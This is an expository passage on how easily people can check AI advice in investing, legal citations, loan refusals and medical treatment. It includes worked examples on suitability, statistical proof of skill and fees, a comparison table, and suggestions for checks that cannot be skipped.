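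Suppose an AI system advises a retired woman to put $40,000 into a fund of small technology companies. According to her profile, she needs the money for a new roof in two years and has no other savings. A reviewer can reject this advice within minutes, because she would have to sell even if prices had just fallen by half. Even if the fund then doubled, the advice would still have been unsuitable, and a savings account would have been a suitable recommendation.

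A suitability check on financial advice depends on the client's recorded profile. If a client ticks the wrong box and the system records "growth" as her aim, the recommendation will look suitable to a reviewer who compares it with the profile. The client is the best person to catch this error, even without financial training, so the system should show her the facts it relied on before she confirms the purchase. Someone who asks a general chatbot where to put her savings may get neither a recorded profile nor a reviewer.

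Returns are much harder to use. Imagine an adviser whose picks truly beat the market by 2 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points around that average. To distinguish this skill from luck at roughly the usual 5% level, someone would need T years of results, where

T = (2 × 10 / 2)² = 100

Even a real advantage would therefore take about a century to establish, so three good years are a weak reason to follow an adviser. Combining the records of many similar advisers could shorten that time only if their results were fairly independent, and advisers who use the same language model may well buy the same shares.

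A customer can check a fund's fees before investing, unlike its future returns. An investment of $100,000 that grows 5% a year is worth about $265,000 after 20 years. If an extra fee reduces growth to 4%, it is worth about $219,000. An AI system that recommends the more expensive of two nearly identical funds needs a reason that justifies the difference of about $46,000, and a reviewer can ask for that reason when the system makes the recommendation.

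### Where the checks fail

The table compares these tasks by what checking the advice requires, how long an error takes to show, and how well the recipient can judge the advice. The times are rough estimates.

| Advice | Cost of checking | Delay before an error shows | User's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, to a doctor | A minute for the patient's facts, an hour or more for the evidence | Hours to years | High, but lower outside her specialty |
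| Treatment, to a patient | The same sources, but harder to interpret | Hours to years | Usually low |
| Citation in a court brief | About ten minutes | Weeks, if an opponent looks | High for lawyers, low for people who represent themselves |
| Refusal of a loan | Minutes to read the credit report, about a month to correct it | Possibly never | Usually low |
| Suitability of an investment | Minutes | None if someone reviews it before the purchase | Low for most customers, high for the reviewer |
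| Expected return of an investment | No adequate check in advance | Decades | Of little help |

Easy checks and expert users are not enough to keep errors out of court briefs. Lawyers have both, as well as an opponent who gains from exposing their mistakes, yet invented cases still reach judges. The process seems to lack a step that nobody can skip, such as an automatic lookup that blocks a filing until someone has resolved every citation it can't find. A longer explanation from the research tool wouldn't help, because a hurried lawyer wouldn't read it.

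The loan applicant has the opposite problem. She has good reason to check the decision and plenty of time, but the lender holds the model and the data, so training her to question algorithms would achieve little. She would benefit more from being told a balance to aim for, and from a regulator who can examine the refusals of thousands of similar applicants.

Doctors have the knowledge to check AI advice, and usually the records, but little time. A useful explanation would show them the two or three patient facts that decide the case next to the guideline passage that makes those facts relevant, and mark any missing information. Spitzer and colleagues did not test this format. A trial of it should measure how often doctors reject wrong advice as well as how often they are right overall.
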